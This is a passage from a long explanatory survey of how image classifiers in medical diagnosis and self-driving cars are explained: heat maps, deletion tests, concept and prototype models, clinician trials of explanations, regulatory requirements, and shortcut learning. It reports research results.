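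The researchers then tested the candidates by editing X-rays. When they swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the network's probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about 0.0001% to about 50%. For the positive image it fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so other features must also have supported that prediction. Both changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. When the researchers moved the shoulders in another negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, its probability rose from 0.001% to 0.8%. The patient's position affected the score, but not enough to change the predicted label.

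The Spanish X-rays exposed the problem, the heat maps and redrawn images suggested causes, and the edits confirmed that the network responded to those causes. Someone who had seen only a few heat maps might have missed the problem. In a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School, Janizek said that such a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many. In the same article, DeGrave said that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent.

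Good results at a second hospital don't rule out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that CNNs could recognise a patient's sex in both collections. If men were more likely to test positive in both places, a network could use sex as a clue and still pass the external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network that had learned to recognise the tube could do well on X-rays from any hospital but miss untreated patients in the emergency department.

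Some shortcuts also affect the whole image, so a heat map can't locate them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looks for these in the data instead of the network, using classifiers called shortcut detectives that are each meant to respond to one property, such as sharpness. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, a diagnostic network could use the same property. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This check is easy to run before training, but it only finds shortcuts for which someone has built a detective.

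### Do heat maps mark the disease?

Developers often show doctors heat maps as if they marked the disease. To test whether they do, Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings on chest X-rays, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). The methods included Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They measured how much each map overlapped with the outline and whether its brightest point fell inside. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, which showed how closely experts agree.

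Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's maps also tended to be more accurate when the network was more confident.

Small findings are difficult to localize partly because the maps are coarse, so a map can mark the right place and still get a low score. If a nodule measures 20 by 20 pixels and lies within one 32 by 32 pixel cell of a Grad-CAM map, a map that marks exactly that cell has an intersection over union of 400 / 1,024 = 0.39. For a finding of 100 by 100 pixels inside a marked block of 4 by 4 cells, the figure is 10,000 / 16,384 = 0.61.

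Nishanth Arun and colleagues compared eight methods in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021). They scored the maps by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a map covers most of the abnormality and little else. They also tested networks that had learned from radiologists' outlines or boxes to locate the abnormality directly:

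| | Heat maps | Network trained to locate the abnormality |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

They also repeated the random-weights test from "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps". Five of the eight methods failed it on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. Most methods were also less consistent than the locating networks across separately trained models. This is weaker evidence against the maps, since two classifiers with the same accuracy may use different parts of an X-ray. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to know where an abnormality is should train a network to locate it.

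That is good advice for finding disease, but it does not establish whether the heat maps are faithful to the classifier. Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung and a chest tube, and the map highlights only the tube. The map is wrong if the classifier relied on the lung, but if the classifier relied on the tube, the map is right and has exposed a flaw in the classifier. The overlap with a radiologist's outline is the same in both cases, so someone would have to paint out the tube and see whether the score falls to tell which is true. A map that matches the outline perfectly could also be wrong, because the classifier might have relied on a marker in the corner.

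### How the test changes the verdict

Deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly, but researchers must choose what replaces the regions they remove. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared four choices on breast MRI scans, using a network that classified each breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Because the network was a vision transformer, the researchers could also make it ignore an image patch entirely instead of painting over it.

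The table shows the area under the confidence curve as patches are removed, starting with the most important. A smaller area is better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients, and gradient attention rollout combines gradients with the transformer's attention weights.

| Order of removal | Painted black | Darkest value in the scan | Painted white | Patch ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
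| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

When black replaces the removed patches, HiResCAM does no better than removing patches at random, and even the best method does only slightly better. When the network ignores the removed patches instead, all three methods clearly beat the random order. The black used here was darker than anything in the test scans, so it probably disrupted the network wherever it appeared. A researcher who used only black patches might conclude that none of the maps was faithful.

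Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout are the best two methods in every column of this table, although Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of the methods depends on the test. The differences between the two are well within the margin of error, but their lead over a random order varies much more across the columns. Despite their similar scores, they produced noticeably different maps for scans without a lesion, so a good score doesn't identify one map as the right explanation.

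Grad-CAM scored much better when each map was specific to one diagnosis. When the researchers averaged each map over all three diagnoses, the score with ignored patches worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for a random order. Some transformer methods produce only one map for all classes, so comparing them with ordinary Grad-CAM is unfair.

The study is a limited guide to CNNs. It used one network, which classified only 57% of 116 test scans correctly. An ordinary CNN also can't ignore a patch in the same way, because its filters need a value at every position. Researchers testing CNNs still have to choose what to replace the patch with, and the study's results are a reason to try several replacements.

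### First the tissue, then the diagnosis

A network can produce an intermediate result that doctors already know how to check, rather than only a finished diagnosis that has to be explained afterwards. Jeffrey De Fauw and colleagues did this for eye disease in *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018). Their system analyses optical coherence tomography scans, which show the layers of the retina in three dimensions. The first network maps the scan by labelling every point as a type of tissue, fluid or scanning artefact. The second network takes only this map as input, estimates the probability of each of ten diagnoses and recommends how urgently the patient should see a specialist.

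An eye doctor can compare the tissue map with the scan and see, for example, whether the first network has mistaken a shadow for fluid. The second network receives only this map, so correcting it could change the diagnosis. The system gave the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 test patients, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best of eight experts who saw only the scan. Annotators had to label tissue by hand in 877 scans, and the second network learned from 14,884 scans with known diagnoses.

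The division also helped when the researchers tried a different type of scanner. The error rate rose to 46.6% because the first network could not label the new images reliably. They retrained only the first network, using 152 hand-labelled scans from the new scanner, and the error rate fell to 3.4% on 116 patients. A single network that went straight from scan to diagnosis would have made the problem harder to identify, and they might have needed many more scans with known diagnoses.

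However, the second network is still a CNN. A doctor can see that its input map showed fluid under the retina, but not how the amount or position of the fluid led to an urgent referral.

### Comparing a lump with earlier cases

IAIA-BL, which Alina Barnett, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues published in 2021, applies prototypes to mammograms. Radiologists pay close attention to the edge, or margin, of a lump in the breast, because a spiky margin suggests cancer more strongly than a smooth one. The network compares parts of a new lump with parts of lumps from its training images, and uses the similarities to score each type of margin. It then calculates the risk of cancer from these scores.

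A radiologist can check whether the network responded to the margin, whether the earlier case really looks similar, and whether the type of margin is right. ProtoPNet allows less checking for birds, because each prototype belongs to a species but has no biological term for the feature it shows. The medical method requires more annotation. Radiologists had to label the margin in every training image and, for a small number of images, mark the pixels that showed it. Training then penalised prototypes that responded outside the marked areas, which discouraged the network from using healthy tissue or other irrelevant parts of the image.

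Barnett and colleagues report that IAIA-BL classified lump margins as accurately as an ordinary network trained on the same data. But a cancer prediction based only on margins leaves out other features a radiologist would consider, such as the lump's shape and density. As with ProtoPNet, parts with a high similarity score may also not look alike to a person.

### Skipping answers that may be wrong

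Information pursuit works through a series of questions about an image, much like a doctor using a checklist. For a mole, the first question might be whether there is a blue-whitish veil, and the next whether the pigment forms a regular network. A CNN answers these questions, but a hair or a blurred image can make an answer unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a version that skips questions whose answers are too uncertain for the given image.

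To measure uncertainty, the more successful of their two versions runs the CNN several times with different units randomly switched off. If p is the probability of "yes" in one run, then

uncertainty = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

If three runs each give p = 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.09 + 0 = 0.09. If they give 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, it is about 0.14 + 0.11 = 0.25, the highest possible value. The first term is meant to capture ambiguity in the image, and the second is meant to capture uncertainty in the network itself. But their sum always equals m(1 − m), where m is the average of p. Three runs of 0.5 would also give 0.25, so the system does not distinguish an image that is ambiguous in every run from one on which the runs disagree.

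The researchers tested the method on three collections of skin images and one of breast ultrasound scans (BrEaST). The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the average number of questions in brackets. The last column shows what would happen if the system could skip exactly those answers that are wrong, which requires knowing the right ones:

| Images | Concept bottleneck | Information pursuit | Skipping uncertain answers | Skipping wrong answers |
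|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 92.0 (8) | 88.0 (8.0) | 92.1 (6.3) | 92.5 (6.1) |
| Derm7pt | 82.0 (38) | 81.8 (26.8) | 83.5 (23.7) | 92.3 (18.4) |
| SkinCon | 75.0 (22) | 74.8 (17.9) | 75.8 (14.9) | 76.6 (14.5) |
| BrEaST | 85.9 (7) | 87.6 (6.3) | 88.1 (6.6) | 89.4 (6.2) |

Skipping uncertain answers made information pursuit more accurate on all four collections and shortened the explanations on three. The advantage over a concept bottleneck is small, though, and on PH2 and SkinCon the bottleneck had a higher AUC. PH2 and BrEaST contain only 200 and 256 images, and accuracy on them varied by three or four points depending on the split between training and test images.

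Nahiduzzaman and colleagues say that their method comes close to skipping exactly the wrong answers, which is true for three of the collections, but on Derm7pt it falls almost nine points short. The CNN is much worse at recognising the concepts there, and some of its wrong answers are evidently confident, so the method cannot catch them. An extended version of the system considers uncertainty when choosing each question, instead of excluding questions whose uncertainty is above a fixed limit. This raised accuracy on Derm7pt to 90.4% with about the same number of questions.

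For example, on one ultrasound scan of a malignant lump, ordinary information pursuit used two questions that are usually informative, but the CNN answered both wrongly and the method labelled the lump benign. The extended version started with questions that the CNN could answer reliably for this scan, and reached the right diagnosis in five steps.

A doctor can check each answer against the image and correct it, but on Derm7pt that means reading about 24 answers per patient. Training also requires many labels, more than 31,000 for Derm7pt's 827 images with 38 concepts each. The study measured whether the answers were right but didn't check whether the CNN found them in the right part of the image. A network that recognises melanoma as a whole could infer the veil that usually goes with it, much as the bird classifiers inferred a bird's body from its head.

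## Do explanations improve doctors' decisions?

Adding an explanation to a prediction may not improve doctors' diagnoses, even if the explanation is faithful. Experiments measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: how accurate the doctors' diagnoses are, how confident they feel, how much they trust the software, and how often they reject its incorrect advice.

Explanations can lead a doctor to repeat more of a network's mistakes without changing the doctor's overall accuracy. Suppose a network labels 100 moles as benign or malignant and gets 80 right. A doctor who accepts 72 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones diagnoses 82 moles correctly. Suppose explanations then make all the network's answers more convincing, so the doctor accepts 76 of the right answers but rejects only 6 of the wrong ones. The doctor's accuracy is still 82%, and the doctor may feel more confident,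 but now repeats 14 of the network's mistakes instead of 10.

Doctors often do better with a good network than without one, so if a trial compares unaided doctors with doctors who see both a prediction and an explanation, any improvement may come from the prediction rather than the explanation. A fair trial also needs doctors who see the same predictions without explanations. If the same doctors work with and without explanations, the order can affect the result, because they may do better the second time they see a case.

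### Heat maps beside a diagnosis

In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage. The doctors worked in three conditions: unaided, with the network's grades, and with the grades plus a heat map from integrated gradients. The trade site Ophthalmology 360 gives their accuracy for moderate or worse disease as 79%, 88% and 89%, respectively. These figures are probably sensitivities, the share of diseased eyes that the doctors recognised, since the site mentions specificity separately. The heat maps added only one point to the result with grades alone, but without that middle condition they would have appeared to add ten. Assistance made the doctors less accurate on patients without retinopathy, according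 to the review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2020).

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one, by Jin and colleagues (2024), 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the network's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made after seeing an explanation were wrong.

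### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) used a kind of concept bottleneck instead of a plain heat map. The researchers trained a ResNet50 on 3,611 images that 14 dermatologists had annotated with features such as black dots near the edge of a mole. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of it, then names the signs and outlines where they appear.

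The researchers asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images in three phases: unaided, with the system's predictions, and with predictions and explanations. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 66.2% in the first phase. The other two phases compare as follows:

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
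| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations raised the clinicians' confidence by about 12% and their trust by about 18%, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The rise in agreement with wrong predictions was not significant either, but its confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the study can't rule out considerable harm. There is also no sign that the clinicians became better at judging when to trust the system. Their trust scores averaged 6.96 for predictions it reported as uncertain and 6.95 for confident ones.

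A second experiment, reported in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), had a better result. It tested an improved system on 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant increase. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the gain is roughly one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

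The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference between the two experiments. In the second, the dermatologists only had to make a diagnosis, without also rating their confidence and trust. The network was more accurate, and the screen showed only the explanation it was most confident in, instead of every feature it had predicted. But the dermatologists saw the same images twice, always with explanations the second time, so some of the gain may come from seeing them again. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because studies in radiology have found that doctors seldom remember images. A control group that saw the images twice without explanations would have tested this directly.

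The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. Without explanations, the dermatologists' gaze stopped at an average of 19.6 points on the screen when they disagreed with a prediction and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. This suggests that they looked harder at disputed cases in both conditions, although eye tracking can't show why someone looks at something.

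Experience does not clearly predict which clinicians benefit from explanations. In the 2024 experiment, clinicians who more often used dermoscopy (examination of the skin under magnification) gained slightly more from explanations, and those who rarely used it tended to do worse with them. The 2025 experiment found no relationship between experience and benefit, but it measured experience by years of practice instead of frequency of dermoscopy use.

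### Opposite reactions to the same explanation

An average can also hide large differences between doctors. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days unaided, 15.7 days with a model's estimates and 14.3 days with the model's prototype-based explanations as well. Only the first improvement was significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days.

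The researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is how far advice changes what a person does. They measured reliance by

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate)

If a sonographer's first estimate is 200 days, the model's is 220 and the final one is 210, the sonographer has moved halfway towards the model's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. That reliance is appropriate if the model's estimate was closer to the fetus's true age, say 218 days, and over-reliance if the sonographer's first estimate was closer, say 202 days. Reliance was appropriate in 65.8% of cases without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

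One participant agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Participants who found the explanations helpful tended to become more accurate, but the researchers could not predict who would find them helpful from what they knew about the participants beforehand. The study is small. Sonographers also normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so the participants may have been unusually willing to follow advice.

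### When the advice is wrong

Explanations would be particularly valuable if they helped doctors notice bad advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of them to see AI predictions with image-based explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Some predictions came from sound models and others from systematically biased ones.

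Sound predictions raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over their unaided level, and by 4.4 points when explanations were added. Biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. A heat map could in principle expose a biased model by highlighting irrelevant parts of the image, but the clinicians evidently didn't use the maps that way often enough to avoid most of the loss of accuracy.

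Wrong AI advice can mislead specialists too. *Inequity in imaging* (2025), a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which it led radiologists to wrong decisions on mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. In an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Even heat maps that the researchers had drawn by hand for the purpose did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, with or without added numerical information.

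An explanation may make a doctor's decision worse by giving a convincing reason for a wrong answer. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls this the "white box paradox". Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and found only six that explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

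Both studies that reported a benefit used explanations designed to make doctors reconsider their judgement. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases for the doctor to compare. Changing how people use AI advice may also help. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to commit to their own judgement before seeing the advice. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports that warnings about AI errors reduced the influence of a biased system, although its participants classified invented tissue samples for invented diseases.

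### Does the kind of explanation matter?

Ud Din and colleagues, who reviewed 51 studies, think explanations improve doctors' decisions. Heat maps and similar scores appeared in 37 of the studies. Clinicians often said they understood or trusted them, but the more rigorous studies seldom found better diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations based on examples and concepts more promising. In a 2025 study of breast cancer diagnosis by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations grew more detailed.

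The evidence for that preference is thin. The review's most rigorous study of example-based explanations is an experiment with 118 people by Mertes and colleagues (2022), who compared two kinds of heat map with counterfactuals, images altered just enough to change the network's answer. The participants preferred the counterfactuals and trusted them more, but they were not medical experts. The largest study of concept-based explanations asked 46 clinicians at six hospitals how useful they found explanations of fetal ultrasound scans. Their answers don't show whether their decisions improved.

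The review also leaves out the experiments by Sayres, Jabbour, Chanda, Nicolson and their colleagues. The dermatology and ultrasound experiments weaken the case for concepts and prototypes, since accuracy rose significantly in only one of the three. The kind of explanation may still matter, but the two dermatology experiments had different results with the same kind, so the network's accuracy and the amount of information on the screen probably matter too.

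Almost all of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. In the melanoma experiments, the doctors had no information about the patient, and the 2025 experiment included only moles suspicious enough for a biopsy. Only four of the 51 studies in the review were prospective and done in clinical settings. One of them, by Liu and colleagues (2025), reported that doctors at three centres graded narrowed neck arteries better with real-time explanations. None of the 51 measured whether patients fared better. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) examined 20 studies of AI for imaging at the bedside or in similar settings, and found that 15 did not mention explainability and none tested whether explanations changed a clinician's decision.

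### Explanation or validation?

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods can't justify a decision about an individual patient. A heat map may highlight the lungs, but the doctor still has to judge whether the network responded to something medically relevant there. People tend to assume it did if they can see something relevant there themselves.

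Ghassemi and colleagues therefore want hospitals to rely on thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places. Similarly, doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how. The researchers still think explanations can help find faults in a model during development or an audit, such as when COVID-19 classifiers responded to markers in the corner of an X-ray.

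Validation only measures how often a system is right. If it is right for 95% of patients, a doctor still doesn't know whether the patient in the room is one of the other 5%. An explanation could help, but only if it leads doctors to reject more wrong predictions, which experiments have rarely found. Chanda and colleagues consider validation important but argue that doctors also need explanations to develop justified trust. In their 2024 study, explanations increased doctors' trust but did not significantly improve their accuracy, so the results support only part of this argument.

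Others value explanations for reasons that don't depend on accuracy. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* (2026) argues that human oversight only works if clinicians can understand how a system reached its output. *Who moved my scan?* (2025) treats explainability as a question of liability, since someone has to answer for a mistake that harms a patient. It adds that opaque systems make predictions harder to discuss with patients. A patient deciding whether to have a mole removed may reasonably want to know why the software classified it as dangerous.

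These are good reasons to want faithful explanations, but not to accept merely plausible ones. A patient who consents because of a feature the network never used has received false information, and a court that relied on the same explanation could misjudge who was at fault. Validation also has limits, because a good result at one hospital may not apply to another, as happened with the pneumonia classifiers. A hospital that must choose between testing a system on its own patients and adding heat maps has better evidence for testing, but it can also use explanations to investigate the failures those tests reveal.

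### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", describe any features that help explain its output. The Act therefore doesn't require a heat map or any other particular kind of explanation. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of the danger of relying on it too much. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

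In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding guiding principles on transparency. The regulators ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic "when available". US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a manufacturer can't avoid FDA regulation of an image classifier by adding an explanation.

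## How are the vision networks of self-driving cars explained?

A self-driving car uses camera images for several tasks, only some of which are classification. A network may classify a road sign or the colour of a traffic light, label a nearby object as a vehicle or a pedestrian, or choose an action such as "stop" directly from the image. Each of these outputs is a choice from a list, so the methods already described apply with little change. Other networks output a number, such as how sharply to turn, or a path for the next few seconds, so there is no class logit to explain. Unlike in medical diagnosis, each output also affects the next input, because turning the wheel changes the camera's view.

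### From a steering command back to the pixels

PilotNet is a CNN that NVIDIA built to steer a car from one front-facing camera. It outputs 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn, rather than a class label. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02, and a straight road, whose radius is infinite, gives 0. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Engineers trained it on road images paired with a human driver's steering. They also added images altered to look as if the car had drifted, paired with steering that would return it to the centre of the lane.

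To find the regions that influence the steering, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, combined the feature maps of all five convolutional layers. The computer averages the maps in each layer into one. It enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, multiplies the two position by position, enlarges the product, and continues in this way down to the pixels. Along a single row of positions, one step might look like this:

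```
average of the upper layer       0     4
enlarged                         0  0  4  4
average of the layer below       3  1  0  2
product                          0  0  0  8
```

The lower layer's strongest value, 3, disappears because the upper layer does not respond there. On real images, the method highlighted lane lines and the lower edges of cars but not a nearly horizontal line from a crosswalk. On roads without painted lanes, it highlighted parked cars or the grass beside the road.

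This calculation never uses the three fully connected layers, which turn the features into a steering command. Giving those layers random weights would ruin the steering but leave the heat map unchanged, so the map would fail the first steps of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. The map also doesn't show which way each feature pushes the steering. If parked cars on the right push the output to the left and a kerb on the left pushes it equally far to the right, the map can highlight both, although their effects cancel.

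A separate test on 200 images provided evidence that these regions affect the steering. Bojarski and colleagues enlarged the highlighted regions by 30 pixels, then shifted either those regions, the rest of the image, or the whole image sideways. Shifting the whole image is like moving the car within its lane, so it should change the steering. Shifting only the highlighted regions changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, while shifting the rest had a much smaller effect.

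PilotNet therefore relied mostly on evidence somewhere in those regions. The test shows less about how precisely the map locates that evidence, because the enlargement could turn a 5-pixel-wide lane line into a 65-pixel-wide band. The researchers also didn't compare their regions with others of the same size, such as regions chosen by an edge detector.

### Attended regions that change nothing

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, built a steering network that produces its own heat map. A CNN turns each video frame into a 10 by 20 grid of features, and a recurrent network gives each of the 200 positions an attention weight. These weights sum to 1 and form the heat map. The network multiplies the features at each position by their weight, then predicts the steering as 1/r, where r is the car's turning radius. A position with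 a weight near 0 can therefore contribute almost nothing to the prediction.

However, a high attention weight doesn't guarantee that a region influences the steering prediction. Kim and Canny compare attention to peripheral vision. The network may attend to bushes because road signs often stand in that part of the image, and later layers may then detect no sign there. To remove such spurious regions from the map, Kim and Canny group the attended areas into patches, black out one patch at a time and measure how much worse the steering prediction becomes. On two collections of driving video, 62% and 58% of the patches were spurious.

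Attention had little effect on accuracy. On one collection, the average steering error was 2.54 degrees for a similar network without attention and between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with it, depending on a training setting. On the other two, attention reduced the error slightly or increased it by less than 0.1 degrees.

Like occlusion, the filter can miss duplicated evidence, such as two lane lines when either is enough to steer by. It can also miss regions that cause errors, because it only measures whether blacking out a region makes the prediction worse. For example, if the human driver went straight but a shadow made the network steer 5 degrees to the left, blacking out the shadow would improve the prediction. The filter would then drop the shadow from the map, although an engineer looking for the cause of the error would want to see it.

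Attention maps may also be too diffuse to be useful. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) added ordinary visual attention to another driving network, ChauffeurNet, but the resulting maps were too vague to make the network more interpretable.

### Reasons in words and reasons from a list

A written explanation can tell a passenger more than a highlighted region of an image. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) trained one network to drive and another to describe the car's actions and give reasons for them, and encouraged the second to attend to the same parts of the scene as the first. It also introduced BDD-X, a collection of 6,984 dashcam videos with over 77 hours of driving and 26,000 annotations, each describing an action and giving a reason. In one example, quoted in *Explanation for Trajectory Planning using Multi-modal Large Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2024),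 the car moves back into the left lane "because the school bus in front of it is stopping".

The reasons came from online workers who watched the videos and imagined that they were driving instructors, so they could only infer why the driver acted. A network that reproduces their sentences has learned what an observer would find plausible. Matching the attention of the two networks helps keep the sentence on the right part of the scene, but Kim and Canny's results show that attended regions often have no effect on the steering. *Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) describes a later London collection that recorded drivers' own commentary as they drove. This should give better evidence of human reasons, but different factors may determine the driving network's output.

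*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) introduced BDD-OIA, a dataset that turns the task into classification. Its busy street scenes contain 8.0 pedestrians and 11.8 vehicles on average. For each scene, a network predicts which of four actions are possible (move forward, stop or slow down, turn left, turn right) and which of 21 reasons apply, such as "traffic light is red" or "solid line on the left". Several actions can be correct at once because the labels cover every action the driver could take, not only the one the driver took. At a green light, for example, moving forward and turning right may both be possible.

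The researchers reported that training a network to give reasons also improved its choice of actions. The actions still may not depend on the reasons, because both can come from the same features, and learning to recognise a red light for one will help with the other. To settle the question with the overwriting test, someone could change "traffic light is red" to "traffic light is green" and see whether the action stays at "stop".

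The quality of the labels is also uncertain. BDD-OIA has 22,924 images, but *Improving Explainable Object-induced Model through Uncertainty for Automated Vehicles* (2024) kept only 11,300 after removing duplicates and images with missing annotations. If copies of an image are in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by memorizing them.

### Changing the street, or the sign

Counterfactual images show how a scene would have to differ for the network to choose another action. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) covers two methods for making them, STEEX and OCTET. Both use generative models to keep the altered image looking like a street. STEEX keeps the layout of the scene and changes the appearance of regions, so it can turn a red light green or change how the road surface looks. OCTET represents the scene as separate objects and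 can also move them, so unlike STEEX, it could show that a network would have driven on if the car ahead had been one lane over.

Without a generative model, the search for a counterfactual explanation would usually end in an adversarial example. Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that the two are formally equivalent and differ in whether the change means something to a person. Restricting the search to realistic images makes the explanation understandable, but it also excludes the faint patterns that networks sometimes rely on. If the decision changes from "stop" to "move forward" when the light in the image turns green, the network responds to the light, but it may also respond to things the generator cannot produce.

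Marks or stickers on a traffic sign can make a classifier misread it even when people still read it correctly. A heat map may help explain the error if it is bright over the sticker and dark over the rest of the sign, but if it is bright over the whole sign, it looks the same as a map for a correct prediction. A tree of questions about the sign's shape, border and symbol could in principle reveal which part the sticker had changed, although GPT-4o became less accurate when led through such a tree. A misread sign may not lead to a wrong action, because a car sees the sign repeatedly as it approaches and may have a map that records it. Tests on single images therefore can't show how dangerous an altered sign is to a complete car.

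### The brake light on the dashboard

Networks such as PilotNet learn by imitating human drivers, which can lead them to learn shortcuts that are easy to miss. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car whose camera sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it.

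Suppose the camera takes 20 frames a second, the driver brakes for two seconds, and the light appears one frame after braking starts. The light is then on in 39 of the 40 braking frames, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is almost always right on recorded drives. On the road, a network that followed this rule would never start to brake, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

De Haan and colleagues did not test the dashboard itself. They gave networks a record of the previous action, for example by printing a symbol for it on the screen of an Atari game. In Pong, the networks with this extra information predicted the expert's recorded moves better but scored fewer points when they played. The paper also reproduces results from another group's driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*:

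| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The numbers of interventions and collisions varied widely, but all three measures of actual driving got worse while prediction improved.

A heat map might reveal that the network relies on the dashboard light, if someone looked at frames in which the light was on. But a heat map shows where the evidence is, not whether it is a cause or an effect of braking. The brake lights of the car ahead are a good reason to brake, and they would look much like the dashboard light on the map. A viewer can tell them apart only by knowing how cars work. Other traces of the driver's last action aren't confined to one part of the image. Braking slows the motion of the whole scene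 from one frame to the next, so a network could detect it anywhere in the image.

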